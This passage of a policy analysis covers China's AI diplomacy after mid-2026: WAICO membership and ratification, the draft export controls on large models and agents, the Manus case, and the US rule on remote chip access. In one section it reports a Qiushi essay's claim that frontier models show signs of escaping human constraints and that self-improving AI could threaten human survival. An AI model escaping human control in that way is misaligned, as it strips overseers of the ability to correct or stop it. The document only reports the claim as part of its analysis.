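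Thailand had not signed by the end of July, but its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening ceremony. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that he and the other guests praised China's contribution and echoed Xi's proposals. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *รอง นรม. และ รมว.กต. ได้ร่วมคณะผู้แทนไทย นำโดย นรม. ร่วมพิธีเปิดการประชุมปัญญาประดิษฐ์โลก ค.ศ. 2026* (2026) instead emphasizes his call for cooperation against cross-border crime and online scams, a serious problem in Southeast Asia. Thailand evidently wanted practical help with its own priorities and could ask for it without signing.

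India sent a fairly junior delegation to Shanghai and, unlike the other founding members of BRICS, did not join WAICO. Besides tensions with China, India's World cites concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies, but it quotes no official. India had also signed the Pax Silica declaration. Indian companies are less cautious, and some start-ups switch from American models to Chinese ones to save money. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation warns that the United States or China could cut off access overnight, though this risk is lower for open-weight models that a company has already downloaded.

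Serbia's membership worries Caster more than Russia's or Belarus's, because it gives WAICO some legitimacy in Europe. He urges the EU to watch which countries follow. Serbia may simply want cheap technology and good relations with Beijing, as many other members do, and its signature alone doesn't show that it shares China's views on human rights.

Ratification may provide better evidence, because the documents governments send to their legislatures often set out a treaty's expected costs and benefits. A Brazilian or Kenyan memorandum that listed cheaper compute as a benefit would suggest a practical motive, while one that emphasized digital sovereignty would better support Caster's view.

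## What China did next, August to December 2026

After the conference, Chinese agencies had to decide how much AI technology to let out of the country, a question they had begun discussing before the plans appeared. In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on some of the models that the cooperation plan encourages countries to share.

### Talks on foreign access to Chinese models

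The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) appeared on 8 July, nine days before the NDRC and the MIIT released their plans. It cited unnamed sources who said Chinese authorities had met technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, and discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the possible restrictions also covered models the companies had not yet released.

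The reports refer to overseas "access", which is broader than downloads. Foreigners can't download a model whose weights are private, but they can still use it through a website or a paid connection to the company's servers. In October the commerce ministry chose to regulate transfers of the technology but not this remote use.

After the conference, on 21 July, Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times story that Beijing was also considering ways to stop Western companies from buying advanced Chinese technology firms. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, listed model weights, training data and chip designs as possible targets. Meanwhile, the MIIT was celebrating the spread of Chinese models. On 20 July, a ministry official said that China's open-source AI models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times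 worldwide (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026).

In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet settled the balance between openness and control. Webster pointed out that Xi followed his support for open source at the conference, which some observers had taken as a final decision, with a point about risk and control, and that Xi had been pairing development with security since 2014. The export controls proposed two months later fit this reading well, since they restrict some technology but make special arrangements for open-source releases.

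### The Manus case and a channel to Washington

The Manus case showed that Beijing would also use its investment rules to keep technology under Chinese control. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, describes the case. Manus, a company known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus said it was independent again.

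The NDRC, which had blocked the sale, issued the cooperation plan three months later. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because the NDRC promised to share technology, not to let foreign buyers acquire the companies that develop it. But foreign investors could now see that moving a Chinese AI company to Singapore did not stop Beijing from intervening.

In September, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. The cooperation plan calls for joint emergency response but names no contact points, so this channel is more concrete than anything in the plan's safety action. But the channel is only between the two governments and gives other countries that use Chinese or American models no direct way to report a problem.

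### The draft export controls of 16 October

On 16 October, the commerce ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. Exporters generally need a license for restricted technologies.

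The table gives the main AI examples from 南风窗 and the commerce ministry.

| Subject | Banned | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; core technology of models that meet at least one of three conditions: 10²⁶ operations of computing, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
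| Agents | High-performance agents used only or mainly in critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | Agents above certain technical limits, such as planning a task in 20 or more steps or coordinating 60 agents at once, with minimum success rates |
| Cybersecurity | AI that generates and alters malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

Chinese data law classifies some sensitive data as "important" and the more sensitive data as "core". The proposed controls also cover computing clusters and the design of advanced AI chips, including chips with stacked components, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

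China's domestic system for grading AI risks has no numerical thresholds, but the export draft has several. Such thresholds are easier to apply but can be crude. A model with 2.1 trillion parameters meets the size condition even if it performs badly. A much smaller but more capable model would have to meet the computing or top-ten condition instead, and whether it ranks in the top ten depends on which ranking officials use.

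According to 南风窗, three Chinese models exceed two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The controls would have little effect on Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, because their weights are already public. They would still apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

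**Exemptions.** The controls do not apply to technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that this exemption covers only past releases. A company that wants to publish a restricted model in the future would need a license, which it would get automatically.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson described this simplified licensing as 即报即出, roughly "file and export at once". The licensing would also apply when Chinese companies build and run their own computing centers abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research using foreign resources or help write international standards.

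Other foreign uses would not require an export license for the model. Customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website, a subscription service or an API, which lets their software send requests to the company's servers. Small versions that run on a customer's device would also be outside the controls. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

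Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before a transfer, and the rule also applies to transfers already under way. It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The rule covers sales of intellectual property, licenses for use abroad and foreign takeovers of the technology's Chinese owner, and the commerce ministry can add other cases.

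Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They give the Ministry of Commerce the recipient's identity and country, the intended use and the expected price. The ministry's announcement describes no approval step, so for now it is collecting information rather than issuing permits. Officials can use this information to see who is buying Chinese AI technology before they finish the rules.

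### How the controls fit the promise to share models

In the third action of the cooperation plan, the NDRC and its partners encourage countries to share large models. The export draft is compatible with this, since it exempts old open-source releases and makes new ones easy. But Chinese companies, which until now could publish large models when they chose, would first have to file with the government, and officials could later make the automatic license harder to get.

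The commerce ministry has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and to remove items that are no longer advanced. That could help foreign users, because models with two trillion parameters may soon be ordinary.

The heaviest restrictions would fall on customers who want to run a closed Chinese model on their own computers. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted to use ERNIE 5.0 to summarize patients' records. It could use the model through an API without a Chinese export license, but the records would go to Baidu's servers. Baidu would need a license to install the model in Nairobi so that the ministry could keep the records there, and the automatic kind is meant for lower-risk arrangements such as a Chinese company's own cloud abroad. The ministry could avoid the problem by downloading Kimi K3 instead, if it had enough chips to run it. The draft thus makes it simpler to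 depend on a Chinese company's servers than to run a closed model locally, although the stated aim of capacity building is to help countries use AI on their own.

Kenya has one advantage here as a signatory of the WAICO agreement. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity building, sharing technology and making rules together. Xinhua's account of the interview repeats the promise. Xi had left his July pledges open to countries outside WAICO, so easier access to restricted technology was the first clear practical benefit of joining. That benefit is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as an international public good, since countries such as India would not receive the same treatment. Its value will depend on what the extra support turns out to be. Open-source releases already get automatic licenses, so the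 support would most likely apply to installing closed models.

Chinese officials and commentators give different reasons for the controls. The spokesperson emphasized the danger of criminals attacking critical infrastructure with AI-written malware and repeated Xi's line that AI must always remain under human control. The analysts quoted by Global Times were more concerned with stopping the outflow of core technologies, now that China exports advanced technology as well as importing it. 南风窗 says Chinese AI governance has entered a stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first.

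The inclusion of solar technology supports the analysts' explanation. The commerce ministry says it controls technology for making silicon and solar cells because these products are increasingly used in areas such as defense and space. That may be true of some of them, but China also dominates the solar industry and has a strong commercial interest in keeping its lead. In July, Xi criticized other countries for stretching the concept of national security. The ministry replies that its controls follow international practice, are narrow and target no particular country.

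### What Chinese companies released

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft came out, and published the weights in November for anyone to download. This is the best evidence so far that the draft has not stopped Chinese companies from sharing new models.

It is unclear whether Moonshot had to register the release. The announcement does not list open-source publication among the cases that require registration, but an open-source license could count as permission to use Chinese technology abroad.

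Alibaba made a different choice in mid-November, when it launched Qwen4-Max as a rival to the leading American models and kept the weights private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Foreign customers can pay to use the model but can't adapt it on their own computers. Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason to keep the weights private, since competitors can't sell access to a model they don't have. The draft controls probably don't explain the decision, because an open release would qualify for an automatic license.

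Together, the two releases show the limits of the third action. The NDRC can encourage open source, but companies own the models and will publish their best ones only while it suits them.

### Faster legislation and lifecycle standards

The NDRC said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole lifecycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The lifecycle standards are the more interesting part, because the NDRC had already promised on 31 July to speed up work on a general AI law. In the ethics plan, the MIIT had recommended lifecycle governance to other countries, but China's own guidance on this was mostly voluntary or in draft.

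Standards would turn the general appeal for ethics at every stage into requirements that engineers can test. For a medical chatbot, a standard could specify how many wrong answers it may give in a test before release, how often to repeat the test and how quickly the hospital must be able to restore an earlier version. A foreign regulator could adopt such a standard or compare it with its own, which it could not do with a general appeal.

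Many Chinese standards, however, are voluntary unless a law or regulation requires companies to follow them, so the effect of the new standards will depend on the planned legislation. If lawmakers require lifecycle testing only for the most dangerous systems, most developers could treat the new standards as optional.

### WAICO after ratification

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the ratification among the results of the session's closing meeting, along with new laws on corruption and Antarctica. The text of the decision appeared the same evening.

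The Standing Committee also removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. Xinhua gives no reason. His ministry had guided the ethics plan and promised to carry out the follow-up work, including courses for developing countries. Such work usually continues under a new minister, but it could easily slow if his successor has other priorities.

EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* describes China as the first of WAICO's 38 founding members to approve the agreement. The number of founding members had not changed since August, despite the American draft letter asking countries to choose sides.

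*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer to a reporter from the Chinese news site The Paper. Guo said that China was taking the lead in ratifying and would now promote WAICO's "physical operation". He said the work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, and that more countries were welcome to join.

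"Physical operation" presumably means an office with staff, a budget and regular meetings. Guo indirectly confirmed that WAICO did not yet have all of these, four months after Xi told the conference it had come into being. Other members also have to complete their approval procedures, as Russia's government did later in November. Until the agreement enters into force, China can prepare the headquarters and recruit staff, but the Council cannot formally adopt a program or admit observers.

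### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival.

These concerns go well beyond the July texts. The cooperation plan's safety action covers cyberattacks, emergencies and misuse by people. Neither it nor Xinhua's summary of the ethics plan mentions loss of control. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but he did not suggest that current models were already escaping it or that humanity's survival was at stake.

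Party officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas their leaders take seriously. But an essay in it is not policy and does not require anyone to test models or stop training them.

The essay also makes it harder to attribute the gap in the cooperation plan to ignorance. If the authorities accept its argument, the obvious next steps would be rules for testing the most capable models before release and an agreement with other governments on when to stop development. The lifecycle standards the NDRC promised in the same month could include the testing rules. The dialogue with Washington is a more natural place than WAICO to discuss the agreement, because the companies with the strongest models are American and Chinese.

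### The American rule on remote use of chips

Chinese companies have often used Nvidia's advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November makes this harder. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that advanced chips now require a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

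The rule first affects the models that China can share. Practitioners told Graylin in July that Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, so losing access to it would probably slow their work. Countries that rely on free Chinese models would then wait longer for improvements, even if Beijing did not limit publication.

It could also affect the second action of the cooperation plan, the offer of affordable computing services to developing countries. Suppose a Chinese cloud company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and sells the capacity cheaply to local universities. Because the data center's customer would be Chinese, the site could need an American license for its chips, and the owner might prefer to lease the space to someone else. The universities could rent directly from the owner, but probably at a higher price.

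The Chinese company could instead use Huawei's chips, which are less advanced. Demand for these chips will rise if Chinese developers lose access to foreign data centers. Officials in Beijing would then have to choose between supplying their own AI companies and supplying universities in Malaysia or Ethiopia. The cooperation plan doesn't commit China to providing any specific amount of computing power, so officials could give domestic companies priority without breaking it.

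The October export draft was meant to make one part of this easier through automatic licenses for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad, but those companies would still need to obtain chips. Smaller services are much less exposed to the American rule. The MAZU weather system, for example, can produce forecasts on fairly modest computers, so the rule is unlikely to stop China from offering it.

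The pressure may increase. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip export controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### APEC and the July pledges

China hosted the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, a year after Xi promoted WAICO at the summit in South Korea. APEC was a difficult place to win formal support for WAICO because it works by consensus, and only six of its 21 members had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam. The Trump administration also opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks, so APEC could agree on training or business use of AI much more easily than on common rules.

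Progress on Xi's own pledges is harder to judge because China does not appear to have published a count of the 5,000 training places, a list of sites for the six regional application centers or a program for the ethics courses. The pledges run for five years, so four months without these details does not mean that China is breaking them. A list of courses with dates and places would show whether the work has started, and would be easy for the government to publish.

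China's October progress report covers its 2024 capacity-building plan and does not cover the July pledges. The first of those pledges that can be checked concerns MAZU, China's early-warning system for weather hazards. China's weather agency expected Djibouti's port to be using the new version by the end of December 2026, and the port's managers will know whether they are receiving its three-day forecasts.
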